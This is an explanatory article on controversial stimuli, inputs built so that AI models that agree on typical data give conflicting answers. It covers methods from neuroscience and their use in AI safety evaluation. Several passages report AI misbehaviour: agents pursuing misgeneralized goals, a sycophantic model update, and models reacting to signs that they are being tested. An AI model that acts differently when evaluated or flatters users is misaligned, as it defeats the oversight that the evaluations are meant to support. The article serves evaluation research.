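# Controversial stimulus pairs: separating AI models that agree on typical inputs

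## Why models that agree on typical inputs can still differ

A controversial stimulus is an input that researchers choose or construct because two or more computational models respond to it in conflicting ways. The method comes from cognitive neuroscience, where scientists use neural networks (programs that learn a task by adjusting many internal numbers) as hypotheses about how the brain sees or reads. Quite different networks often fit the same observations equally well. An image that one network classifies as a 3 and another as a 7 can show which one fits better, because people's answers to it cannot match both. AI safety researchers face a related problem because two systems can score alike on every standard test and still behave differently in situations the tests didn't cover.

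### Basic terms

A representation is the pattern of internal activity that an input produces at a given layer of a model, where a layer is one stage in the computation from input to answer. For example, when a phone groups photos by the people in them, its software turns each face into a representation, in this case a long list of numbers, and groups faces with similar lists. Another phone might sort the same photos into the same groups using quite different lists.

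The training objective is the quantity that training optimised, such as classification accuracy or a reward. A parent sets a similar objective by paying a child a coin for every evening the bedroom floor is clear, regardless of anything else.

A trained model's internal objective is what its behaviour is organised to bring about, and it can differ from the training objective. Similarly, a child who is paid to keep a room tidy may come to like tidiness, or may just push everything under the bed so that the floor is empty by six o'clock. The parent pays in either case, so the payments don't show which habit the child has learned. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) makes the same distinction for machine learning. Developers write the training objective, but they cannot directly write the internal one, because training selects models by their outputs,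 whatever goal lies behind those outputs. Researchers disagree about what aims, if any, today's language models have. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that several accounts of a system's beliefs and goals may predict the same behaviour, and that there may be no fact about which account is right.

A controversial pair is two inputs that researchers choose because models disagree about how they relate, such as which is likelier or how far apart they are. For example, two estate agents might rank flats by value, one using floor area and the other using the number of rooms. They would agree about most pairs, since bigger flats tend to have more rooms, but they would disagree about a controversial pair such as a huge one-room loft and a cramped five-room flat.

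### Why ordinary inputs produce agreement

Most tests of models use inputs sampled at random from the usual distribution, without regard to how the models respond to them. Different models tend to agree on such inputs for two reasons.

Flexible models converge on the data they learned from. If two classifiers each label 99% of the test images correctly, they can disagree on at most 2% of those images, however different they are inside. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) point out in *Controversial Stimuli* that models with high test accuracy must mostly agree on images from their training distribution. A wide variety of large networks can reach that accuracy. On handwritten digits, for instance, designs that work in qualitatively different ways all score close to perfect.

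Models that differ can also score about equally well when they are compared with the brain. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) compared 47 image and video models with brain scans of ten people who had watched short video clips. They counted a model as effectively equivalent to the best one if its average score fell within the best model's 95% confidence interval. For most of the visual regions they examined, several models met this criterion. The top scorers differed in training data, training objective and overall architecture.

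Some evidence suggests that these models agree because they have become alike inside, but the likeness is partial, and the scores that measure it can mislead. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) collects studies in which networks with different random starting points, architectures and training objectives learned similar representations, more so as size and performance grew. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared language models on reasoning problems using a standard similarity score with a maximum of 1. The average was 0.875 in the layers before the models' decision stage but only 0.274 in the layers after it. Even the high average is hard to interpret, because in a baseline comparison untrained networks scored higher (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Some of the measured similarity must therefore come from how engineers build such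 networks rather than from anything the networks learned. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) also reports image classifiers with almost the same error measure on test images (1.19 and 1.18) whose representations had an average correlation of only 0.55 after the best linear matching.

The other reason models agree is that the features they rely on vary together in ordinary inputs. Golan and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that tells pets from wild animals. Owners usually photograph their pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with SLR cameras. A network could therefore score very well by using camera-related artefacts, which people may not be able to see, instead of the animal's shape.

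A network that does use shape would agree with this one on most random test photos, because the camera and the animal nearly always point to the same answer. The two networks disagree when shown a phone snapshot of a fox in a garden and a professional portrait of a spaniel. The shape-based network rates the spaniel as the likelier pet, while the camera-based network picks the fox. Accuracy doesn't show which network is more like a human observer. As Golan and colleagues point out, the camera-based network might even be the more accurate of the two, despite being less like a human.

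More test photos from the same source would not help, since they would contain the same coincidence. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents that a single training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data (examples kept back from training) but behave very differently in use. Its examples come from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records.

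### How much random pairs miss

A small calculation gives a sense of the cost. Suppose that two scorers rank inputs, each by one feature, and that the two features correlate at 0.95. Suppose also that the features are jointly normal, meaning that together they follow a two-dimensional bell curve. Draw two inputs at random. The scorers put them in the same order with probability

1/2 + arcsin(0.95)/π ≈ 0.90.

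To see why, take the difference between the two inputs on each feature. The scorers agree when both differences have the same sign. These differences are again jointly normal, with mean zero and correlation 0.95. A suitable rescaling turns the stretched cloud of possible differences into a round one, in which every direction is equally likely. The directions with conflicting signs then fill two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arccos(0.95), or about 18.2 degrees. Together the wedges cover 36.4 of the 360 degrees, so the scorers disagree about 10% of the time. The formula is a version of Greiner's relation, which appears in *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) as τ = (2/π) arcsin(ρ). Here ρ is the correlation and τ is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders, so the probability of the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

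Two hundred random pairs therefore yield roughly 20 disagreements. The other 180 pairs affect both scorers' results in the same way, so they don't help compare the two. Most of the 20 are also close calls, because when two inputs differ on one feature by one standard deviation of such differences, the other feature points the opposite way only about 0.1% of the time.

The scorers disagree on every pair selected for conflict. Suppose human judges side with scorer A on 70% of the pairs where the scorers disagree. In the random sample, A then leads 14 to 6, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time. In 200 selected pairs, A leads 140 to 60, which chance would almost never produce. The advantage of selected pairs grows as the features become more correlated, because random pairs then contain fewer disagreements. At a correlation of 0.99, 200 random pairs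 contain about nine. Real features are seldom exactly normal, so these figures are illustrations, not estimates for any particular pair of models.

### How the method developed

The method is based on the statistical theory of optimal experimental design, in which researchers choose, before collecting any data, the experiment they expect to reduce uncertainty the most. Here the uncertainty is about which model generated the data, and it equals one bit when two models are equally probable. A test removes all of this uncertainty if the models predict different answers with certainty, and none if they predict the same answer.

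*Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition* (Wang and Simoncelli, 2008) turned this way of thinking into a practical procedure for images. For images with N pixels, taking one sample from each orthant (the many-dimensional counterpart of a quadrant) would require 2^N images, so no experiment could cover the space. Wang and Simoncelli instead had a computer build pairs of images. The two images in a pair get the same score from one model and scores as far apart as possible from the other. The models then swap roles to produce another pair.

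One of Wang and Simoncelli's illustrations concerns the perceived contrast between a square and its background. One model uses the difference in luminance, and its rival divides that difference by the luminance of the background. For example, a square of luminance 20 on a background of 10 and a square of 110 on a background of 100 both have a difference of 10, but their ratios are 1 and 0.1. If people readily see more contrast in one of the two, the difference model is wrong, but that would not prove the ratio model right. Wang and Simoncelli state that their method can falsify a model but cannot fully validate its competitor.

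*I Am Going MAD* (2020) extended the competition to image classifiers, selecting the images they disagreed on most from a large unlabelled collection. In the same year, Golan and colleagues introduced the term "controversial stimuli". Their search could start from random noise and adjust the image until two classifiers confidently gave it different labels, without having to stay near a natural photograph. They regarded optimal experimental design as the ideal, but found it hard to apply to complex networks without strong assumptions, so they used a simpler disagreement score. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) moved back towards the ideal by using Bayesian experimental design to choose a whole set of stimuli.

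The logic also works outside image recognition. *Toward 'Computational-Rationality' Approaches to Arbitrating Models of Cognition* compared four models of how people judge their confidence in what they perceive. The researchers simulated all four, then ran their experiment only under the conditions where the predictions diverged most. The experiment revealed differences between two models that had previously seemed equivalent.

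"Making models disagree to learn how brains compute", a review of the field by Tal Golan, Heiko Schütt and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, was published in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience* on 28 August 2026. According to the Kriegeskorte Lab's announcement, *New Publication* (2026), the review starts from the idea that flexibility can make very different networks look similarly consistent with the data, and that stimuli that force conflicting predictions make experiments more informative. Kriegeskorte, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, explains in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* that at most one of two conflicting models can be right, and that "we usually find that all our current models are wrong".

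### Equal scores and different aims

In AI safety, the most concerning difference between models is often a difference in objectives, and tests can miss it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward. During training it was always at the right-hand end of the level, so reaching the coin also meant reaching the end. In the calculation above, these two features would have a correlation of 1, so the formula gives agreement with probability 1, and no number of ordinary levels can separate the two aims.

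The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still ran and dodged competently, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. When they trained other agents with the coin placed randomly in just 2% of the levels, so that the two aims sometimes conflicted, the agents pursued the coin far more reliably. The original agent's behaviour fitted both moving right and moving towards the tall wall at the end, and Langosco and colleagues needed extra experiments to favour moving right.

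*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a similar agent, which earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order. In training, an expert partner took the correct route, and the agent learned to follow the partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that took a wrong route, the agent followed that one too, even though it lost reward and its observations included the loss.

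A benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, has the same weakness as the ordinary levels of the game. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) formally states that if two hypotheses about a model's alignment imply the same distribution over everything an evaluation can observe, no rule based on those observations can tell them apart. The model's behaviour outside the evaluation may still depend on which hypothesis is true. A model may also react to signs that it is being tested, in which case the choice of test changes the behaviour being measured. Equal benchmark scores therefore do not show that two models have the same aims, even if more questions of the same kind are added.

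## Choosing the models to compare and the controls

Anyone planning such a comparison must first decide which models to compare and how much of their inner workings to examine. They also need a baseline, because even two versions of the same model, trained separately in the same way, will disagree on some inputs.

### Three kinds of comparison

The easiest models to compare are a model and its fine-tuned descendant. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, more specific dataset, for example to make it follow instructions. Parent and descendant normally share an architecture and a tokeniser, which splits text into the short pieces (tokens) that a language model reads. A researcher can therefore give both the same input and subtract one model's internal activity from the other's, unit by unit. Most work on model diffing, the study of what differs between two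 models, has used such pairs. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) reports that this work has helped to explain how narrow fine-tuning can make a model misbehave much more broadly.

Two model versions from one developer may be closely related or may share little beyond the name, and outsiders often can't tell which. The purpose of comparing them is usually to find out what an update changed. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that turned out to be sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest, but do not show, that model diffing could have flagged this before release. Developers can also compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how the model began to show signs of recognising evaluations.

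Independently built models are the hardest to compare. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen have different tokenisers and different internal units, so the 500th unit in one has no counterpart in the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken matched the two models' tokens, then trained a crosscoder, a program that learns a common dictionary of features for both models, on 100 million pairs of activations. They reserved part of the dictionary for features found in only one model. They found a Qwen feature for agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism, and amplifying either one shifted that model's answers in the expected direction. But most of the features assigned to a single model did not capture any meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also depended on the crosscoder's random starting values. The Communist Party feature appeared in all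 three runs, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared in only two. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend using the method for screening and following it with other tests.

Comparing models by their representational geometry, the set of distances between a model's representations of different inputs, avoids the problem of matching units. A layer with 512 units and a layer with 4,096 each give one distance for any two inputs, so a researcher can check whether both models place a spaniel nearer to a fox than to a cat without knowing which units correspond.

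### What access permits

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into black-box, grey-box and white-box levels. The table shows what each level allows in a search for controversial stimuli.

| What the researcher has | Level | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Black-box | Picking, from a stock of inputs, those that the models answer differently |
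| Output probabilities | Grey-box | Finding sentences that the models rank in opposite orders, and noticing shifts too small to change an answer |
| Activations | Grey-box | Comparing representational geometries and internal features |
| Weights, and therefore gradients | White-box | Constructing new inputs by adjusting them step by step to increase the disagreement |

Outputs are enough for any of the three kinds of comparison, though they don't show how each model reached its answer. Probabilities are harder to compare when the models use different tokenisers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured disagreement token by token, so they could not apply their measure across model families. They suggest converting the probabilities to the level of bytes or whole words. Using pairs of sentences avoids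 some of this difficulty, because each model only has to rank the two sentences on its own scale.

In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues reported that outside evaluators often had only black-box access, and days rather than weeks to use it. Comparing versions of a model also requires the older one to remain available after it is replaced. Training a second copy of a model from scratch requires the training data and code, even for someone who has the full weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes access to the data and code as "outside-the-box" access and describes it as highly limited for outsiders.

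### Several training instances per objective

A training instance is one trained copy of a model. Instances of the same model share their architecture, data and training objective, and differ only in their random starting point, which is set by a number called a seed. If two networks with different objectives disagree about an input, the cause may be the objectives or the random start. Researchers can train several instances for each objective, measure how much instances with the same objective disagree, and subtract that amount from the disagreement between networks with different objectives.

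*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) compared image models that had gone through different pretraining (the long, general first stage of training) before fine-tuning on photographs of birds. The average similarity between them was about 0.80. Two models with the same pretraining, fine-tuned with different seeds, reached only about 0.89, so the difference in pretraining might explain a gap of about 0.09, rather than the full 0.20 between 0.80 and a perfect score of 1.

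Even that baseline is probably too generous, since only the fine-tuning was repeated. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) pretrained a model with 43 different seeds and fine-tuned each copy ten times. The pretraining seed accounted for 73.6% of the variance in how the fine-tuned models generalised. In another experiment, 266 copies generalised differently after fine-tuning even though they all started it with almost exactly the same pretraining loss (a measure of prediction error).

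Three instances for each of two objectives give six pairs with the same objective and nine with different ones. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) used ten instances for each of three objectives, which gives 45 same-objective pairs per objective. These pairs are not independent, because each instance appears in nine of them. To account for this, the study repeated the calculation, leaving out one instance at a time.

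Researchers should measure same-objective disagreement on the selected inputs, because ordinary inputs would make it look too small. Fehlauer and colleagues compared language models that differed only in their seeds and found the most disagreement on rare tokens and on content words such as nouns. Alexander D'Amour, in *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021), reports that copies with nearly identical test scores sometimes varied ten times as much on stress tests. A search for controversial inputs is likely to select inputs like these.

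Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, built this control into the search itself. They compared six networks as explanations of how people judge the similarity of faces. All six had the same architecture but different training: one learned to categorise objects, for instance, and another to infer the shape, texture and lighting behind an image of a face. The researchers trained three instances of each model and used them as follows:

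- **The data-generating instance** stood in for the human participants during the search by supplying simulated judgments of how different two faces looked.
- **The reference instance** supplied the model's predictions, and the search favoured faces for which the correct model's reference instance predicted the simulated judgments better than any rival's. The same instance later supplied the predictions that the researchers compared with real people's judgments.
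- **The held-out instance** took no part in the search. It generated the data for a model recovery test, a simulation in which one candidate produces the data and the analysis must identify which one it was.

If the same network had both generated and predicted the judgments, its predictions would have been perfect, and the search could have succeeded by exploiting that network's quirks. With the held-out instances, Guo and colleagues recovered the correct model more often from controversial faces than from random ones, for all three types of face image in the study. They generated 36 controversial sets for each type, excluded those with visibly unnatural faces, and kept 12 based on model recovery before showing any to participants.

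Using three instances guards against results that depend on a particular random initialization, but not against the effects of other design choices. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they implemented each objective in only one way, so some of the differences may come from implementation details. They also used one architecture throughout, which helped isolate the effect of training but left open whether the results hold for other architectures.

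### When retraining costs too much

Few researchers can train a large language model even twice, so one compromise is to repeat only part of the experiment. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used about 1.07 trillion tokens for its experiments with three-billion-parameter models, so it ran three seeds for only one configuration. An extra training stage on artificial sequences consistently raised the average score, by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. Its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a single run could have suggested either harm or benefit.

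Another option is to repeat only the fine-tuning. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model with 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in the seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This spread of 7.7 points was larger than every effect of data or training recipe that they had been trying to interpret. They then estimated how many runs of each version a reliable comparison would take:

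n ≈ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ/Δ)²

σ is the standard deviation between runs (4.4 points), and Δ is the difference to detect. The two constants correspond to a 5% false-alarm rate and a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would need about 11 runs per version, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would need about 40, more than they could run. Even σ was uncertain, since three runs are compatible with a true value anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

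Other measures barely varied. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their reasoning was typically between 132 and 152 words long. When only a few runs are available, it can help to look for a more stable measure before looking for more computing power. Repeating the fine-tuning can help show what it did to one particular parent model, but not whether another parent would have responded the same way.

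A substitute that takes less compute is to compare checkpoints from a single run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with one billion parameters, varying the initial weights in ten and the order of the training data in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between the last checkpoints of one run also tended to vary more between runs (R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship). This finding concerns benchmark scores, not representations. Neighbouring checkpoints share the same random start, so comparing them can't show whether a different start would have led to a different internal solution.

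Researchers can also use instances that others have trained. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) released 45 new training runs, with nine seeds for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. These models are tiny by current standards, and a baseline from them may not fit larger models, since Fehlauer and colleagues found that the larger models in this range agreed more by the end of training.

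If none of this is possible, the comparison can still show that two trained models differ, but not that their objectives are the reason. This is a serious limitation for a neuroscientist, because each network represents a hypothesis about what the brain is optimised to do. But a safety evaluator often cares about the particular model that people will use, and a dangerous difference matters even if it came from the random initial weights.

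### How flexible fitting can hide differences

When the judges are people, researchers must also decide how much to adjust each model before comparing its answers with theirs. Suppose the task is to pick the odd one out from a big red ball, a big blue ball and a small red ball. A model that gives most weight to size picks the small ball, while one that gives most weight to colour picks the blue ball. If researchers reweight each model's features to fit people's answers, both models can give either answer, and the original difference disappears.

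Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured how serious this problem is. They used a large collection of human judgments in which each person saw three photographs, drawn from a set of 1,854, and chose the odd one out. For each of 20 vision networks, they multiplied the representations by an adjustable matrix W and took the inner product of two transformed representations as the similarity S of the two images. The predicted probability that image a is the odd one out of a, b and c was

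exp(S_bc/T) / [exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T)],

where T controls how random the answers are. Image a is thus a likely choice when b and c resemble each other. For a network with 1,024 output features, W contains more than a million adjustable numbers.

Fitting W to the human judgments improved the predictions and nearly eliminated some of the differences between models. Without fitting, a vision transformer trained to classify images predicted 53.7% of the choices, and a version of OpenAI's CLIP, trained to match images with text, predicted 47.8%. After fitting, they predicted 59.3% and 59.6%.

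Avitan and Golan then tested whether the best-fitting model would be the right one. They treated each fitted network in turn as the true source of the data and set T so that its answers varied as much as people's do. People's choices matched the majority of other participants 67.8% of the time, which served as the noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given how much participants differ. The source network generated answers to new sets of three images. They then fitted all 20 networks from scratch, including the source, and tested each on images it had not been fitted to. They counted the simulation as a success if the source network predicted the answers best.

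They repeated this with 30 random seeds for each amount of data. The seeds determined which images appeared, not how the networks were trained. With 20 possible source models, this gave 600 simulations for each of 18 data sizes, from 50 training trials to 4.2 million. Guessing would pick the true model 5% of the time. With thousands of trials, the true model came out best in fewer than 20% of simulations. With 100,000 trials, typical of a smaller experiment, it did so in fewer than half, and with 4.2 million, in fewer than 80%.

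Recovery was no better when every network had 500 features, so unequal numbers of adjustable parameters did not explain the failures. With ten more networks in the comparison, recovery levelled off near 70%. Avitan and Golan also tried the easier task of identifying only the kind of training objective (supervised, self-supervised or image–text matching), and the selected network belonged to the right group 73.7% of the time. The errors were systematic, with the CLIP network often selected for data that another network had generated.

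Fitting made the networks' representational geometries more similar. Networks were harder to recover if they had to change more to match people, or if their fitted representations spread over more dimensions. A plausible explanation is that the true source has to relearn a large adjustment from limited, noisy data, while a rival that starts closer to human judgments has less to learn.

Less flexible fitting made the true model easier to identify but lowered predictive accuracy. Avitan and Golan recommend running recovery simulations with realistic noise before trusting the winning model. They also suggest choosing stimuli that make models disagree, restricting the mapping (by ruling out negative feature values, for example), and building better hypotheses into the models so that they need less adjustment afterwards. They report percentages for only one task and one set of networks, and leave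 open how severe the problem is for brain recordings. The simulations were also easier than a real experiment because the true model, which in a real experiment is the human brain, was always among the candidates.

Guo and colleagues took the restrictive route and did not fit their networks to human judgments, except to choose each network's best layer using other participants' data. They compared only the order in which models and people ranked the face pairs. Comparing two AI models through a learned mapping carries a related risk. Jiralerspong and Bricken note that standard crosscoders favour features that both models share, so they reserved space for features found in only one.

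### Stating in advance what counts as a difference

Researchers who try enough inputs, layers and measures will find a disagreement somewhere. Before looking at the results, they should write down the measure, the rule for selecting inputs, the grounds for excluding data and the smallest difference that would matter. Kirouane and Petrocheilos, for example, predicted that training on carefully selected examples would beat training on random ones by more than two points. The two versions ended half a point apart, and because they had set the threshold in advance, they could not reinterpret the small gap as a success.

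A claim that two models are the same needs its own criterion, because a small or noisy experiment can easily miss a real difference. Avitan and Golan used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference larger than a margin fixed beforehand. They set the margin at 0.05 and used the test to check that a change in their fitting method had not affected accuracy.

An evaluator comparing a model before and after an update could combine these ideas. With three fine-tuning instances of each version, the evaluator could use one of each to find controversial prompts, then measure how much more often the remaining instances disagree between versions than within a version. The evaluator might set the margin for this extra disagreement at ten percentage points. If the whole confidence interval lies above ten, the update made a difference that matters. If it lies entirely between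 minus ten and ten, any difference on those prompts is too small to matter by that standard. If it crosses ten, the question remains open, and the evaluator needs more instances or more prompts rather than a new margin.

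## Finding inputs on which the models' outputs conflict

After choosing the models and the controls, researchers need a measure of how strongly two models disagree about an input and a way to find inputs that score high on it. They can score every input in a large collection and keep those with the highest scores, or they can build new inputs by changing a starting input in small steps to increase the disagreement. The right measure depends on whether the models produce a single score, a set of labels or the probability of a sentence.

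### Moving one score while holding the other fixed

Wang and Simoncelli designed maximum differentiation competition for models that produce a single score, such as the contrast or quality of an image. Starting from an ordinary stimulus, they maximize and minimize each model's score while holding the other model's score fixed, which gives four new stimuli.

Their contrast example, with its difference model and ratio model, can be worked out with arithmetic. Suppose a screen can show luminances from 10 to 110, and the starting stimulus is a square of 60 on a background of 50. Holding the difference at 10 gives the extremes 20 on 10 and 110 on 100, which test the difference model. Holding the ratio at 0.2 gives 12 on 10 (difference 2) and 110 on about 91.7 (difference about 18.3), which test the ratio model.

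Images with thousands of pixels need a numerical search. Wang and Simoncelli compared two measures of how far a distorted photograph departs from the original. Mean squared error averages the squared differences between pixels, while structural similarity compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small patches. To change the similarity score while holding the error fixed, they proceeded as follows:

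1. Add random noise to the original photograph and record the error.
2. Calculate the gradient of each measure, a list of how fast the measure would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter.
3. Remove from the similarity gradient the part that lies along the error gradient.
4. Move the image a small step in the remaining direction.
5. Correct the small drift in the error by moving the image along the error gradient until the error returns to its recorded value.
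6. Repeat from step 2 until the image hardly changes.

With G₁ as the gradient of the fixed measure and G₂ as that of the other, the direction in step 4 is

G = G₂ − [(G₂·G₁)/(G₁·G₁)] G₁.

For example, if an image has two pixels, with G₁ = (1, 1) and G₂ = (3, 1), the formula gives G = (3, 1) − 2 × (1, 1) = (1, −1), so the search brightens the first pixel and darkens the second by the same amount. The fixed measure changes by 1 − 1 = 0 and the other by 3 − 1 = 2.

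Wang and Simoncelli found that with very little starting noise, all four final images looked just like the original, so nobody could have used them to judge between the models.

plenoptic's *MAD Competition Usage*, a guide to a software library for such experiments, reports that removing one gradient from the other works less well in general. The library instead minimises or maximises one measure while penalising changes in the other. The user has to find a suitable weight for the penalty by trial and error. In the guide's example, a portrait of Marie Curie, the weights for the four images were 10,000, 1,000,000, 1 and 10. The finished images can also show what a measure ignores. When the search raised the squared error while holding structural similarity fixed, Curie's two-tone grey collar became black and white, because structural similarity largely disregards such changes in local contrast.

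### A score for conflicting labels

A classifier gives a probability for each of several labels, so there is no single score to hold fixed. For their 2020 image study, Golan and colleagues therefore looked for one image that would push two classifiers towards different labels. To find an image that model A labels 7 and model B labels 3, they scored each image x by

c(x) = min{ p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) },

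where p_A(7) is the probability that the image contains a 7 according to model A. The score is high only if A detects a 7 and no 3, while B detects a 3 and no 7.

People may see two digits in an odd image, or none, so Golan and colleagues adapted the models to give every digit its own probability between 0 and 1. Because these probabilities don't have to add up to 1, p_A(7) and p_B(3) are not enough, and the other two terms are necessary. If the probabilities had to add up to 1, a model that gave 0.9 to one digit could give at most 0.1 to the other.

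The table shows the score for four invented images, with the average of the four terms for comparison.

| | Clear conflict | Both models detect only a 7 | Both models detect both digits | B is undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p_A(7) | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 1 − p_A(3) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| p_B(3) | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 1 − p_B(7) | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| **Score (minimum)** | **0.85** | **0.01** | **0.10** | **0.50** |
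| Average | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.745 |

In the first column, A gives 0.90 to "7" and 0.05 to "3", while B gives 0.85 to "3" and 0.10 to "7". B's probability for "3" is the lowest of the four terms, so the score is 0.85. An average would be a poor substitute for the minimum because it lets a very confident model make up for an undecided one. In the last column, A's confidence raises the average to almost 0.75 even though B's output favors neither digit.

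Golan and colleagues treated a score of at least 0.75 as sufficiently controversial. The cut-off is a convention. It ensures that the models' probabilities for each of the two digits differ by at least 0.5, since a score of c implies a difference of at least 2c − 1. Two identical models can never score above 0.5, because their terms for the 7 are p and 1 − p, one of which is always 0.5 or less.

Strong conflicts also give an experimenter much more information than mild ones. Optimal experimental design, which *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience* applies to comparing models, quantifies this difference. Suppose A and B are equally likely to be correct at the outset, and a person's answer to "is there a 7?" follows the probabilities of the correct model. If A gives 0.90 and B gives 0.10, one answer provides about 0.53 bits of information on average. At 0.75 and 0.25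 it provides 0.19 bits, and at 0.60 and 0.40 only 0.03, about one-eighteenth as much as in the first case.

### Why the models need calibration first

The score compares one model's probabilities with another's, so a probability of 0.9 should mean roughly the same thing in both. Neural networks are often overconfident, and without a correction, such a model could pass the 0.75 cut-off on slight evidence. The conflict might then be due mostly to its inflated probabilities.

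Golan and colleagues corrected each model by multiplying all its logits by one number and adding another. A logit expresses a probability p as log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 0.5 and has no upper or lower limit. Halving a logit of 4, for instance, lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.88. The correction changed each model's probabilities but not which digit had the highest one.

For the digit models, the researchers chose the two numbers that made the probabilities best fit the test images. In a second experiment, they used seven models that sort small colour photographs into ten categories, such as cats and horses. These models varied widely in accuracy, so the researchers instead set the median probability to 0.9 for categories that were present and 0.1 for those that were absent. Both methods rely on ordinary images, so the corrected probabilities could still be badly wrong for images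 far from these, where a search may end.

### From noise to a controversial image

Each search began with an image of random noise. The program calculated how changing each pixel would affect the score, adjusted the image to raise the score, and repeated this until the score stopped improving. One published image, which one model labels 7 and another labels 3, took 373 steps.

The plain minimum is awkward to climb. Only the lowest of the four terms affects it, so the program might improve one term while another gets worse, then have to switch. Golan and colleagues used a smooth version:

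−log Σ exp(−α xᵢ)

The four xᵢ are the logits of the four terms, and α controls how closely the formula follows the true minimum. In the clear conflict above, the logits are about 2.20, 2.94, 1.73 and 2.20. The weakest term (B's probability for the 3) gets 39% of the weight in the next step when α is 1, and 98% when α is 10. The researchers ran the search with α at 1, then continued from the same image at 10 and finally at 100, so the early steps improved all four terms together and the last ones concentrated on the weakest. If the final score was below 0.85, they started again from new noise, up to a total of five attempts.

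One of the digit models runs an optimisation to classify each image, which rules out the usual formula for the gradient. For all the digit models, the researchers therefore estimated the gradient by making pixels slightly brighter and darker and measuring how the score changed. A digit image has 784 pixels, so each estimate takes 1,568 evaluations of the score. This method was slower than the standard one, but it got stuck at low scores less often because it started with large changes in brightness and then made them smaller. For the photo classifiers, the standard method rarely got stuck, and most searches succeeded at the first attempt.

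Starting from noise also makes the result easier to interpret, because any recognisable shape that emerges must come from the models. If the search started from a handwritten 3, part of the 3 might remain in the final image even though neither model had responded to it.

However, such images may look unlike any photograph. Wang and Simoncelli noted the same problem with their method, since a failure on a very unnatural image might only show that the model should not be used on such images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) describes a search constrained by a generative adversarial network, a type of network trained to produce realistic images. The search targeted four classifiers of everyday objects, but other models also disagreed about the resulting images. Pairs of models drawn from 17 that the search had not targeted agreed on average only 67.2%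 of the time.

### Pairs of sentences

Language models can assign a probability to any sentence, but people find it hard to put a number on how likely a sentence is. Their ratings also depend on what they have just read, so an ordinary sentence may seem more natural after a garbled one. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) therefore asked people which of two sentences they would be more likely to encounter, so that every judgment involved the same explicit comparison.

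The researchers compared nine models, all far weaker than today's. The simplest was a 2-gram model, which predicts each word from the one before it using counts of word pairs, and the most advanced was GPT-2. When the researchers paired eight-word sentences from Reddit at random, two models ranked the two sentences in the same order 84.5% of the time on average. The figure was 93.3% for GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a network trained to fill in missing words.

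The researchers first looked for conflicts among human-written sentences. They calculated the probability of 231,725 Reddit sentences under each model and converted the probabilities to ranks from 0 (least probable) to 1 (most probable). Ranking made calibration unnecessary, because "above the median" means the same for every model. They kept sentences that at least one model ranked above the median and another ranked below it. This left 85,749 sentences, which can form about 3.7 billion pairs.

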